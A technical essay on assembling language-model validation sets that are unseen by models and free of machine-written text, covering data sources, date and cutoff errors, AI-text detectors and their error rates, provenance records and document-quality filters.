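Visokay and colleagues measured an $s$ of 0.72 on one benchmark of machine-generated English text. Combining that value with Pew Research Center's 10% and a false-positive rate of 1% gives a $p$ of about 13%, so the correction closes only a small part of the gap.

The rest must come from how the two teams chose and prepared the pages. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excluded 42% of what Common Crawl had captured, and they removed menus and other surrounding text before scoring. Pew Research Center scored the whole text of each page. The teams also used different thresholds. These choices made a large difference to the same detector's false-positive rate on English pages from before 2022, which was 4.5% in one study and about 1% in the other. Visokay and colleagues' higher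 estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram, because the second detector they added as an independent check did little better than chance on real web pages, by their own analysis.

A developer building a validation set needs to know the share of AI text among new pages of the kind they plan to collect. Visokay and colleagues estimate that share in the whole archive at 29.5% for .com pages, 14.6% for .org and about 6% for .edu and .gov. When they ranked sites by how many well-linked sites link to them, the share rose from 11.6% in the top group, which includes Mozilla and the Financial Times, to 27.5% in the bottom group, which is mainly small businesses and personal sites. They also cite an audit by Russell and colleagues of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, in which about 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers.

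Choosing a better source can help more than filtering a bad one. If half the pages in a pool are machine-written, and a detector removes 72% of them along with 4.5% of the human-written pages, 23% of the remaining pages are still machine-written. In a pool that starts at 6%, the same detector leaves 1.8%. A detector as accurate as Graphite's tests suggest would bring the first pool down to about 2%, but only if people published model output without editing it. Government and university pages are cleaner sources, but they can't represent the rest of the web.

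### Established sets and newly published text

The easiest option is an established public set, such as the OLMo 3 validation set that *Byte Language Models* used. Three of its sources, C4, the Pile and WikiText-103, predate ChatGPT, so almost all their text was written by people. The set is also already collected, and older published results are available for comparison. However, other developers may have trained on it. This is a minor problem in *Byte Language Models*, where every model trained on the same corpus, ClimbMix, but a serious one when the models come from different companies.

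One way to address leakage is to use newly published text. For *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan and colleagues collect a new dataset for each evaluation from fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, code and documentation published within a set period. They drop samples that are too short or contain abnormal runs of characters, remove near-duplicates, and convert the text to one standard form of Unicode.

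Tan and colleagues acknowledge that checking publication dates against training cutoffs can't guarantee unseen text. The dates and cutoffs may be incomplete, and a model may have trained on a copy of a document that appeared elsewhere. The risk grows with time because developers of later models can train on the published samples, so the dataset needs regular replacement. After each replacement, anyone comparing a new model with the 80 scored on the July 2026 text has to rerun those 80 on the new text.

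None of the filters that Tan and colleagues describe is designed to detect machine-written text. The filters for short and garbled samples probably raise its share slightly, because models rarely produce garbled text. It is hard to guess how much of the July 2026 dataset is machine-written. Graphite's 50% applies to web articles in general, and the audit of newspapers suggests that professional news contains much less. None of these prevalence studies measured source code, which supplies five of the dataset's fourteen categories. Until someone checks, a small difference between two models on this dataset could mean that one of them writes more like the models that people used in July 2026.

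### Text that was not online

Old print is the surest source of human writing, and a book that nobody has scanned can't be in any training data. But scanning projects usually aim to make books available. Harvard Library began digitising its collection with Google in 2006. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) describe retrieving the scans and releasing the text of 983,004 volumes, or 242 billion tokens. Before the release, a sample of these books would have made a fairly good validation set, at least for models from companies other than Google, which held the scans. Within about a year, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) had used the books to train TypewriterLM, the 7-billion-parameter model described in *A Language Model from 1913*. Its training corpus held 54 billion tokens of historical English, 97.7% of them from Institutional Books, and the training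 run went through the corpus about two and a half times.

An archive can also open without an announcement that model developers would notice. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) built a corpus of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. He had to leave out the national library's digital collection, which has the best newspapers of the period, because its server blocked access to the text in summer 2026. By November, anyone could download the public-domain part without logging in. A developer who relies on an archive being closed should record when they last checked, and stop treating the text as unseen once the archive opens.

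Scanned print has other drawbacks. About 60% of the Harvard volumes date from between 1820 and 1920, so they mainly test how well a model predicts the prose of that century. The software that turns page images into text also makes mistakes. In a sample that Kocur corrected by hand, 0.68% of characters were wrong where the text was legible, but 45% of the passages were too damaged to correct. If a developer uses a language model to read the scans, the model may replace an unclear word with a likelier one, and the text is then machine-processed. A newly scanned book may also not be new text, because another edition may have been online for decades. Kocur notes that ordinary duplicate searches miss such pairs because a clean transcription and an error-ridden scan share so few exact word sequences.

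Private records written before late 2022 come closest to meeting both conditions. Letters, internal reports, meeting notes and a company's own code were never on the web, and no chatbot was available to draft them. But one organisation's files cover a narrow range of text, and outsiders can't check a result on text that the owner won't share. Private records also sometimes become public. The Enron emails in the Pile were internal company messages until US regulators released them during an investigation.

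Developers can also pay people to write. They know when each text was written, can request text in the domains they lack, and can get the author's permission at the outset. Cost limits how much they can collect: at an assumed 20 cents a word, the 100,000 tokens that Magnusson and colleagues drew for a typical domain would cost about 15,000 dollars. Text written to order also differs from what people write for their own reasons, so an invented complaint to a landlord is a poor substitute for a real one.

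The harder problem with commissioned writing is that the writers may use a model, and nobody can reliably prove it afterwards. Visokay and colleagues describe how the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026, after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the question was still open when Visokay and colleagues wrote. It is safer to record the writing as it happens. AITDNA, a dataset that they used to test detectors, contains 353 English essays and scientific texts by recruited authors. The authors wrote 95 without AI and the other 258 with a model, and the dataset gives the share of tokens that the model produced in each text, typically about three-quarters. A developer who commissions text could keep similar records and accept only texts in which a model produced no tokens.

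Unscripted speech is another source of new human language, because people in conversation rarely have time to consult a chatbot. Recordings of interviews, lessons or public meetings could supply language that most corpora lack. But a recorded speech may follow a script that a model drafted, and automatic transcription often tidies speech by dropping repetitions and fixing broken sentences. Human transcribers also tidy speech, but they at least don't introduce a model's phrasing. Well-known transcripts are no more likely to be new to a model than other public text. TypewriterLM's training data, for example, includes 193 million tokens of British parliamentary debates and 39 million tokens of London court proceedings.

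### When dates and cutoffs are wrong

Most of these choices depend on knowing when someone wrote a text and when a model's training data ends, but both dates are often wrong or missing.

The text on a web page can be much older or newer than the page's publication date. A site launched in July 2026 can republish articles from 2018, and a filter that checks only the date will accept them as unseen. If the owner of a 2016 travel guide has a chatbot rewrite it in 2025 and keeps the original date, the machine-written text will look like human writing from before ChatGPT. An archived copy is better evidence, because text in a 2021 snapshot can't be more recent than 2021. However, developers train language models on Common Crawl, the best-known archive of that kind.

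Library catalogues have similar problems. Cargnelutti and colleagues found a usable date for only 67.8% of the Harvard collection. Some records had an incomplete year, and the dates for periodicals usually covered a journal's whole run instead of the specific volume.

Enforcing a date limit on Kocur's corpus took a lot of work. The catalogues supplied dates between 1800 and 1918, and Kocur then searched the text for signs of later writing, such as modern words, copyright notices and later years. Many of the matches were false alarms. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, a loan agreement from 1908 ran until 1968, and scanning software had misread the year 1289 as 1989. The search also missed modern books that contained no modern words. A separate check of 3,978 documents from outside the Polish digital libraries found 13 scans from a lending collection that holds modern editions, none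 of which could be identified from the date field.

Some later text stayed in the corpus anyway. One of its two sources, a library of transcribed literature, sorts works by literary period and puts translations under the period of the original, so 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s got in. Kocur counted 90 documents from this source that are certainly too late, which make up 0.04% of the corpus by bytes. Adding every work whose author or translator lived past 1918 gives an upper limit of 0.38%. This is a small and well-documented error for a corpus compiled from catalogue data, but a validation set that nobody checked for later text could contain much more of it.

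Scans of old books also contain modern text added by the people who handle them. Luo and colleagues had to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from books printed before 1914. They report that an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

Training cutoffs are no more reliable than publication dates. Some developers don't disclose them. Luo and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues showing that a model's stated cutoff can differ from its effective one. Even developers who try to enforce a cutoff can fail. Luo and colleagues mention a 13-billion-parameter model with an intended cutoff of 1930 that could name the US president of 1936.

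They also built a test that can reveal such failures. It measures how well a model predicts short descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, each including the event's year. Models trained only on historical text had higher bits per byte on events after their cutoffs, while Llama 3.1, a modern model, scored about equally well across all periods. Running the same test on recent events, month by month, might roughly indicate an undisclosed cutoff. But it would probably show when the training data becomes sparse, and a few later documents could still be present.

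For models that anyone can download, a simpler safeguard is to collect only text that appeared after the newest model's release. Whatever a model's stated cutoff, its developers can't have trained it on text that appeared after they released it. This doesn't work for models that companies run on their own servers and may update without notice, and it doesn't exclude older text that was reposted after the release.

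### New topics and unseen text

A model usually predicts text from after its training cutoff less well than older text. This may be because it memorised parts of the older text, or because the newer text contains names, events and words that are newer than the training data. A developer who wants to know how much leakage inflated a score needs to separate these two causes.

Studies of change over time show that new subject matter has its own effect on model performance. According to Kocur's summary, Lazaridou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models get worse on text from after their training period, and that making them larger does not by itself solve the problem. In 2022, Luu and colleagues found the same kind of decline on eight tasks, and further training on newer text recovered only part of the loss. Tan and colleagues report that two other projects, FreshBench and a compression-based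 study by Yucheng Li and colleagues, have measured how models' predictions change with the age of the text.

Kocur isolated the effect of vocabulary by placing words from before and after 1918 in matched sentences. The largest model trained on the Polish corpus, with 349 million parameters, scored about 3.1 bits per byte worse on the later words than on the earlier ones. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap, so the later words weren't simply harder to predict. If words this unfamiliar made up 1% of a validation set's bytes, they would add 0.031 bits per byte to the score. That is about 5% of a score of 0.641, as large as many of the differences that developers try to measure. The effect on a current model should be smaller, because far fewer new words appear in a few months than in a century, and a new name becomes easy to predict once it has appeared in the document.

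To separate the effect of having seen a text from the effect of changes over time, a developer needs both seen and unseen text from the same period. Suppose a newspaper put some of its 2021 articles online, where they became part of a model's training data, and ran others only in print. The model scores 0.60 bits per byte on the online articles, 0.63 on the print-only ones and 0.66 on articles from after its cutoff. The first difference of 0.03 comes from having seen the text, and the second from what has changed since 2021. This works only if the three groups are otherwise alike. Machine-written text can distort the comparison because it is easy for models to predict. If the newspaper's staff had started to draft articles with a chatbot, the newest group might score 0.63, as if nothing had changed since 2021.

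New topics matter most when the models have different cutoffs, because a model from 2023 has missed more news than a model from 2026. The handicap isn't always large. In the scores that Tan and colleagues published for July 2026, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, released in July 2023, had a compression rate of 7.99% on news, where lower is better. Qwen3-14B, which is slightly larger and came out almost two years later, scored 8.35%. The extra news that Llama 2 had missed evidently mattered less than other differences between the two models, such as their training data. Still, a developer should list the models' cutoffs beside their scores and be wary of small differences between an old model and a new one. Experiments that compare training recipes avoid the problem if all the training data ends on the same date.

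### Permission to use the text

Being able to read a text online doesn't give a developer the right to copy or republish it. Cargnelutti and colleagues released only the volumes listed as public domain in the rights database of HathiTrust, a partnership of research libraries. They chose a noncommercial licence and asked users to accept the terms and leave contact details. The legal status of a book may be unclear even when it is more than a century old. In Kocur's corpus, 93.0% of the documents from the Internet Archive had a public-domain statement from the library that holds the original, but 17,386 had no rights statement.

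New text is usually under copyright from the moment someone writes it. A developer's right to use it without permission depends on the country and the use, and scoring a model in private raises fewer problems than publishing the documents. Using private records also requires consent from the people who wrote them, and often from the people they mention. For commissioned work, a contract can settle these questions in advance. The developer should use it to tell the writers whether their text will go to other companies' models and whether the set may become public.

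## Screening out machine-written and machine-processed text

A small share of machine-written text can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a language model wrote 10% of a validation set, measured in bytes. On the human-written part, model A scores 0.80 bits per byte and model B scores 0.795, so B is slightly better at predicting what people write. On the machine-written part, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.50, perhaps because A is related to the model that wrote it. The overall scores are

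$$S_A = 0.9(0.80) + 0.1(0.40) = 0.760, \qquad S_B = 0.9(0.795) + 0.1(0.50) = 0.7655.$$

A wins, although B predicts people better. If B leads by $d_h$ on human text and A leads by $d_m$ on machine text, A comes out ahead once the machine-written share exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{d_h}{d_h + d_m}.$$

In this example $p^*$ is 4.8%, but it would be 1% if B's lead on human text were only 0.001. Developers therefore need a cleaner set to compare two similar models than to tell a good model from a bad one.

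### How models score machine-written text

A model's loss on its own output can be less than half its loss on human text. In *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis*, Chang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had two models edit human texts and write new ones on the same subjects, then scored each text with the model that had produced it. The perplexities below are for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained to follow instructions.

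| Kind of text | Written by people | Edited by the model | Generated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 28.02 | 8.47 | 2.93 |
| News articles | 12.84 | 8.39 | 8.21 |
| Wikipedia descriptions | 9.71 | 6.41 | 2.56 |
| arXiv abstracts | 20.11 | 8.71 | 2.98 |

When converted to loss per token, the results for generated reviews, descriptions and abstracts were 59% to 68% lower than for the human ones. The loss on generated news was only 18% lower, possibly because its prompts contained human-written highlights of each article. Editing lowered the loss by 17% to 36%, so text that a person first wrote can still be much too easy to predict for the model that revised it. The other model, GPT-2, had no lower loss on its own edits than on human text, on average. GPT-2 was never trained to follow instructions, so it probably did little real editing.

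Models also differ in how well they predict each other. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model's perplexity on its own text with its perplexity on text from other writers. On material from CNN, the median ratio of the first to the second was 0.53 for human text, 0.52 for Claude's text and 1.1 for text from a Llama 2 chat model. The model predicted the Llama 2 text about as well as its own, and Claude's text about as poorly as human text. On a second news dataset the ratios were 0.91, 0.72 and 0.94, so it no longer predicted the Llama 2 text clearly better than human text.

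These results support the assumption that machine text favours some models over others, but they don't show how often it changes a ranking. Both studies scored chat models, whereas developers mostly use validation loss to compare base models. Neither study ranked several models on the same validation set with and without its machine-written part. A developer could run that test with little effort by adding known model output to a clean set and rescoring the models.

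### Rules for text that a model has processed

Writers use language models in several ways, some of which leave their wording intact. The loss measures how well a model predicts wording, not ideas, so the rules below depend on who chose the words.

| What the model did | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Generated the text | Exclude it, even if a person edited the draft afterwards. |
| Edited human text | Use the author's original. Without it, exclude the text unless a record shows that the model fixed only isolated errors. |
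| Translated human text | Exclude it. Accept a human translation only if a named person made it before machine translation was in wide use. |
| Summarised human text | Exclude the summary. The source document can stay. |
| Corrected a scan | Use the uncorrected scan or a correction made by hand. Accept the model's version only if a person has checked every change against the page image. |
| Extracted text from a page | Accept it if a character-by-character comparison shows that the model only deleted material. |

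Edited text is the hardest case because editing ranges from adding a comma to rewriting everything. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) measured the size of an edit as the distance between the embeddings of the original and edited texts. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and identical texts are at distance 0. After inspecting examples by hand, the researchers treated edits with a distance below 0.03 as too small to change the authorship. When they applied nine of the default edits in Grammarly, a writing assistant, "Fix any mistakes" changed texts the least, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" changed them the most. A developer could reasonably accept text edited only to fix mistakes, but usually has no original to check that nothing else changed.

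Translations need their own rule because detectors may miss machine translation. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations outside the detector's scope. Excluding all translations is simpler. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, did this when they selected human-written Czech texts, because some translators might have used machine translation.

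*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) describes an extraction procedure that others can copy. The study covers nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The researchers had a small OpenAI model reproduce each essay without formatting marks, page headers or the essay question. They compared each copy with the original character by character, had the model flag suspicious differences, and checked all of the roughly 1,200 flagged cases by hand. Nearly all the changes were deletions of material that was not part of the essay, and the researchers reversed the few other changes. It is safer to ask the model only which lines to keep and have an ordinary program copy them, because the model then generates none of the text.

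Developers should screen text after extraction, because leftover material can mislead a detector. Cleaning changed the label of 1,015 admissions essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to non-AI. The Pangram documentation also excludes reference lists and warns about artifacts from PDF files, so developers should remove both before running the detector.

### How detectors work

Detectors fall into two main families. Likelihood-based tests score a text with a language model, much as a validation run does, and treat unusually predictable text as machine-written. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) found that in both English and Chinese, ChatGPT's answers clustered at low perplexity, while human answers had a long tail of high values. Among later tests, DetectGPT makes small edits to a text and measures how its likelihood changes, and Binoculars compares the perplexities from two closely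 related models to account for some subjects being more predictable than others. These tests need no labelled examples, but they depend on the choice of scoring model.

Trained classifiers learn from examples to tell machine-written text from human-written text. Pangram's developers generate a machine-written counterpart to each human text, so that the classifier can't separate the two by subject. They also search for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags as machine-written and train it further on those.

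Most classifiers were built to separate fully human text from fully generated text, and they handle edited text poorly. EditLens gives a graded score instead. Thai and colleagues took human texts from before 2022, had language models edit them using a collection of 303 instructions, and measured the distance between each original $x$ and its edited version $y$:

$$\Delta(x, y) = 1 - \cos\big(e(x), e(y)\big),$$

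where $e$ is the embedding. They then trained a 24-billion-parameter model to estimate $\Delta$ from $y$ alone, since a detector normally has no access to the original. To check the measure, three experienced readers judged which of two edited versions contained more AI editing. Their choices agreed moderately well with the distances (0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

On the team's own test set, EditLens was 94% accurate at separating human text from text that a model had edited or generated, compared with 81% for Pangram's older classifier. Most of the team works for Pangram, so an outside test is more informative. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, ran two smaller versions of EditLens on 273,420 edits of 980 human documents. The better version detected 91% of edited texts at a setting that wrongly flagged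 5% of human texts. However, their editing instructions came from the EditLens paper, so the detector may have trained on some of them.

Shan and colleagues also explain why detectors built for generated text miss edited text. They measured 14 features of style, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. Generated text had a much more varied vocabulary than human text and a more even distribution of words. Editing barely changed the variety of vocabulary and made the distribution slightly less even. It mainly lowered the proportion of content words, a feature that hardly distinguished generated text from human text. A classifier using the 14 features was good at telling edited text from generated text but much worse at telling it from human text.

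A graded score can also be too low. When experts edited machine-written drafts, the EditLens score fell in 89% of cases, by an average of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. A machine draft that a person has revised can therefore look like human writing with some machine editing. The newer *MixDetect* (2026) scores every word, so it can distinguish a light edit of a whole document from a heavy edit of one paragraph. Its overall scores hardly change when people make ordinary edits, and they rank texts much as EditLens does.

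### How often detectors are wrong

In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on text of known origin. The human text was 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before ChatGPT by 99 authors and taken from blogs, fiction and scientific papers. Three recent models wrote 297 passages from a short prompt, and another 297 after reading five samples of an author's work and being told to imitate the style.

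| Detector | Human text flagged | Short prompt: missed | Imitated style: missed | Imitated scientific style: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 3.8% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

Error rates differed widely between kinds of text, which the averages don't show. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction, about 10% of the human-written stories. Pangram missed 48% of the scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author, but only 1% of imitated fiction across all three models. Even when a detector flagged none of the 495 human-written passages, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.6% if the passages were independent. It could be higher here because each author supplied five passages, so they were not fully independent.

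Short texts are harder to screen. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one. According to Chicago Booth, where both researchers work, the test used about 2,000 human passages of six kinds, from novels to restaurant reviews, and counterparts written by four models. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages, and that its error rate generally stayed below 1% on short ones. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most 1% of longer human texts but had trouble with very short ones. The open-source detector was far worse, wrongly flagging up to 78% of human text according to BFI's summary of the study, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). A forum domain made of two-sentence replies may therefore be impossible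 to screen, and a developer would do better to use replies posted before late 2022.

In a smaller check reported in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly labelled all 200 human texts and all 200 machine texts. But the human texts came from a public benchmark for detectors, and commercial detectors may well have been trained on such a benchmark or its sources.

False positives may also fall unevenly across groups of writers. The admissions study cites a 2023 paper by Liang and colleagues, which found that the detectors of that time were biased against non-native English writers. The study itself found few false positives among people who applied before ChatGPT's release, each of whom submitted at least five essays. GPTZero wrongly gave its high-confidence "AI" label to at least one essay from 0.8% of these applicants, and Pangram wrongly gave its "AI" label to at least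 one from 0.3%. About half of the study's applicants came from institutions outside the United States. If all the errors had fallen on that half, its rates would be about 1.6% and 0.6%. However, these applicants were aiming for a competitive graduate programme, so the figures may not hold for people still learning English.

Pangram and GPTZero can also label a text "mixed". In the same study, counting mixed and low-confidence labels as AI raised GPTZero's false positives per essay about tenfold. A developer who wants to exclude edited text as well as generated text has to accept some of that increase or use a detector designed for edits.

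### Expert readers

People who often use language models for writing can spot machine-written text as well as the best automatic detectors. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired readers to judge 300 English non-fiction articles, half by people and half by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. The majority vote of five readers who often used such models for writing was wrong on one article. Of the automatic detectors, only Pangram did about as well. Readers with little such experience caught 57% of the machine-written articles in the first round but also flagged 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, though they were confident in their answers.

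A single expert is much less reliable than five. Over the whole study, individual experts caught between 59% and 97% of the machine-written articles. The weakest, who relied too heavily on informality as a sign of a human author, did well until o1-pro appeared, then caught 17% of its articles and none of those it wrote when instructed to sound human. Professional experience with the type of text does not replace experience with models. Five admissions officers who rated essays for the study of applications had only a 70% chance of rating a random AI essay as more machine-like than a random human one, with GPTZero's labels taken as correct.

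Russell and colleagues paid each reader two dollars per article, so a vote of five readers cost ten dollars. At that rate, checking all 7,000 samples in a dataset like that of Tan and colleagues would cost 70,000 dollars. Checking a random sample of 300 would cost 3,000 dollars and would show whether the automatic screening had missed many machine-written texts. The readers would need practice with text from newer models, because the models in the study are now about two years old.

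### Estimating the share in a whole corpus

When developers compare possible sources, they need to know how much of each one is machine-written, but not yet which documents. They can correct a detector's count for its known errors, as Visokay and colleagues did for the web, or they can count words. Suppose a word occurs $h$ times per million words in human text, $m$ times in model output and $c$ times in the corpus. If the corpus is a mixture of the two, the machine-written share is

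$$p = \frac{c - h}{m - h}.$$

With $h = 50$, $m = 250$ and $c = 90$, the share is 20%. A serious estimate would combine data on hundreds of words. The method assumes that people still write as they did when $h$ was measured. That may not be true, because Pew Research Center's counts show that words typical of model output became common on the web well before many pages were machine-written. If people now use the word 70 times per million, the true share in the example is 11%.

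Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a score for a whole corpus that requires no examples of machine text. They compute three features for each document: the variety of its vocabulary, how quickly word sequences become rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. They average each feature over the corpus, leaving out extreme values, and measure how far the result $f$ lies from the average $\mu$ of text known to be human:

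$$s = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^{\mathsf{T}}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f - \mu)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary and correlate in human text, so deviations that are rare in human text count for more. A corpus fails the test if it scores higher than nearly all clean samples.

Myakala and colleagues have so far tested the method only on a very small scale, using 36 corpora of 20 documents each that mixed human-style sentences with repetitive templates written by hand. The score ranked the corpora by machine-written share with a correlation of 0.930, but variety of vocabulary alone did better, at 0.969. That feature may fail on real model output, because Myakala and colleagues expect contamination to reduce variety, while Shan and colleagues found that eight recent models used a more varied vocabulary than people. The score might still rise, since the formula counts deviations in either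 direction, but the deviations could cancel out in a corpus that contained both less varied and more varied machine text.

For a validation set, the most useful result is that the false-positive rate depended heavily on which documents were used to set the threshold. When Myakala and colleagues used the same 15 documents that they had used to define normal text, a test meant to flag 5% of clean samples flagged 21% in three of the six domains. Using 100 separate documents brought the rate to between 4% and 7% in all six. They have not yet compared their score with the simplest alternative, averaging ordinary detectors' scores over a corpus.

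### What remains after screening

The machine-written share of a screened set depends on the pool as well as the detector. If a detector catches a share $s$ of machine-written documents and wrongly flags a share $f$ of human ones, a pool with machine-written share $p$ becomes a set with share

$$p' = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written documents and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If 35% of the pool is machine-written, roughly the share that Pew Research Center's detector flagged among recent dated pages, the documents that pass screening are 3.5% of the original pool that is machine-written and 64.35% that is human-written. The screened set is then 5.2% machine-written, which is still above the 4.8% at which model A overtook model B in the opening example, so model A still wrongly ranks first. If only 1% of the pool is machine-written,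 the same detector leaves a screened set that is 0.1% machine-written.

The detector would have to catch 99.8% of the machine-written documents to cut their share from 35% to 0.1% with the same rate of false positives. The best detectors catch that many when the text comes from a short prompt, but not when it imitates an author's style or has been edited. A developer can't tell which of these kinds of text a web pool contains. A second detector helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and all three detectors in Epoch AI's test missed the most in scientific writing.

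A cleaner source therefore helps more than a moderately better detector, and the detector then serves mainly as a check. In the pool with 1% machine-written documents, about 52% of the documents it flags are human-written, so removing them all would discard more human text than machine text. The flagged documents make up less than 2% of that pool, so expert readers could examine them.

If the only available source contains a lot of machine-written text, the developer can lower the detector's threshold. Suppose this raises the catch rate to 99% and the false positive rate to 5%. The pool that is 35% machine-written then yields a set that is 0.6% machine-written. The 5% of human documents lost are not a random sample, so removing them can bias the set, even though the web supplies more human documents than anyone needs.

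### Human prose that detectors discard

A likelihood-based test removes the human texts that are easiest to predict. Contracts, weather reports, product specifications and plainly written news all have low perplexity for reasons unrelated to machine writing. Suppose the human text in a set averages 0.80 bits per byte. If the test discards 5% of it, and the discarded text averages 0.55, the remaining text averages 0.813, which is 1.6% higher. This shift matters more because it varies between models. A model that is especially good at formulaic prose loses more of the text on which it does well.

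The likelihood test can fail when human text is predictable. Chang and colleagues used GPT-2's likelihoods to separate human news articles from articles GPT-2 had generated, and did slightly worse than guessing because GPT-2 assigned similar likelihoods to both. The same test worked well on film reviews. A trained classifier separated the news articles almost perfectly.

The choice of scoring model can also bias the set. If a developer screens with a Llama model and removes everything it predicts well, the remaining text will be harder for Llama models than a fair sample would be, which puts them at a disadvantage against other model families. Developers should therefore avoid likelihood-based tests for validation data, including commercial detectors that rely on them. Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies across a text, and Pangram as a classifier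 that does not use perplexity.

Classifiers have selection effects too, as Originality.ai's false positives in fiction show, but a developer can measure them by running the detector on text from the same domain dated before ChatGPT's release and seeing which kinds of human writing it flags. If it flags 10% of old short stories and 1% of old blog posts, the developer should expect it to flag similar shares of new human-written ones, and either use a different detector for fiction or include only old stories. Publishing the share of documents removed from each domain lets others judge how much the screening has altered the set.

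### Provenance records and calibration

Records of how someone wrote a text are better evidence of its origin than its wording is. A word processor's edit history shows whether sentences grew and changed over several hours or arrived in one pasted block. Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article, so a developer can take the last one from before ChatGPT's release, although many models will have trained on it. Code repositories also keep histories, but their dates come from the author's computer and are easy to alter.

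None of these records is proof, because a writer can retype a chatbot's answer by hand. But faking a convincing drafting process takes effort, and few people would bother for a text that nobody is grading. For commissioned writing, the developer can require a text editor with no built-in assistant and keep the full edit history, along with the author's name, the date and a statement about the tools used.

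Model providers could supply another kind of record by watermarking what their models write. Chang and colleagues built a watermark that also records whether the model was editing existing text or writing new text. The model slightly favours one half of its vocabulary when editing and another, randomly chosen half when writing new text. A program given both halves can count the tokens from each and test whether either half appears more often than chance would explain. The method distinguished human, edited and newly written text with about 86% accuracy for GPT-2 and 90% for Llama 3. It works only if the provider cooperates, so text without a watermark may still be machine-written.

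Testing a detector also requires records of this kind, because its false-positive rate can only be measured on text known to be human. Most tests use writing from before late 2022, which is convenient but may overstate the detector's accuracy. Thai and colleagues, for example, trained EditLens on well-known public collections of reviews, news and web pages, and a test on the same collections would measure its performance on familiar text. Nor can developers use old text to measure how a detector handles people who have since picked up a chatbot's vocabulary. For that, they need recent writing with an edit history, even if there is too little of it to serve as the validation set.

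To measure what share of machine text a detector misses, a developer needs matched examples of human and machine writing. Milička and colleagues took 500 English texts of about 2,000 words, published before 2021 and covering many genres. They gave the first 500 words of each to 13 models to continue, and kept the author's own continuation for comparison. They did the same with 676 Czech texts, which are useful because most tests of detectors use English. The newest of the models is GPT-4.5, from early 2025, so a developer would have to generate new continuations with models in current use.

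Calibrating a detector takes little human text. If the detector flags none of 300 independent human-written documents, the developer can be about 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 1%. Error rates differ widely between fiction, science and short reviews, so each domain needs its own 300 documents.

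## Judging document quality without favouring one model

Text that people wrote can still be unsuitable for a validation set. Developers often speak of its "quality", which can mean either that it is intact or that it is valuable. Intact text has no leftover menus or markup, scanning errors or missing parts, and it is not spam. Valuable text is informative and well written. A rambling forum post about a broken boiler is not very valuable even if it is intact, and a good physics lecture is still valuable if the text stops mid-sentence.

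Every validation set needs intact text. If damaged documents make up 2% of a set's bytes, and a model scores 3.0 bits per byte on them and 0.641 on the rest, they raise its overall score to 0.688, or by 7%. Damaged documents can also distort comparisons between models, because a model trained on badly extracted web pages may predict leftover menus better than a model trained on clean text.

Whether the text also needs to be valuable depends on what the validation set is meant to measure. A developer who wants to know how well a model predicts textbooks should collect textbooks. In a general-purpose set, removing dull or clumsy writing makes the sample less representative of what people write. It is safer to decide what is valuable when choosing sources and domains, where others can see and dispute the decision, than to hide it in a quality score.

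*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) found that damaged text affects training differently from text with low quality scores. The researchers shuffled the tokens in some documents and trained models on datasets with different shares of shuffled text. Models trained on a dataset with less shuffled text usually had a lower loss on the more damaged data than models trained on that data itself. When the researchers ranked web pages with a quality classifier instead, they found no such pattern. They concluded that the classifier's score mostly measures similarity of style or subject.

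### Rules on length, symbols and repetition

The simplest filters count features of a document. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains how the developers of FineWeb, a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens, chose their rules. They computed more than 50 statistics on two versions of an old crawl, one of which had more adverts, keyword lists and badly formatted text. They drew up 16 possible rules from values that were more common in the worse version. They tested these by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens of filtered text, and kept three of the rules.

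| FineWeb removes a document if | Tokens removed |
|---|---|
| At most 12% of its lines end in punctuation | 10.1% |
| At least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines | 12.5% |
| At least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters | 3.7% |

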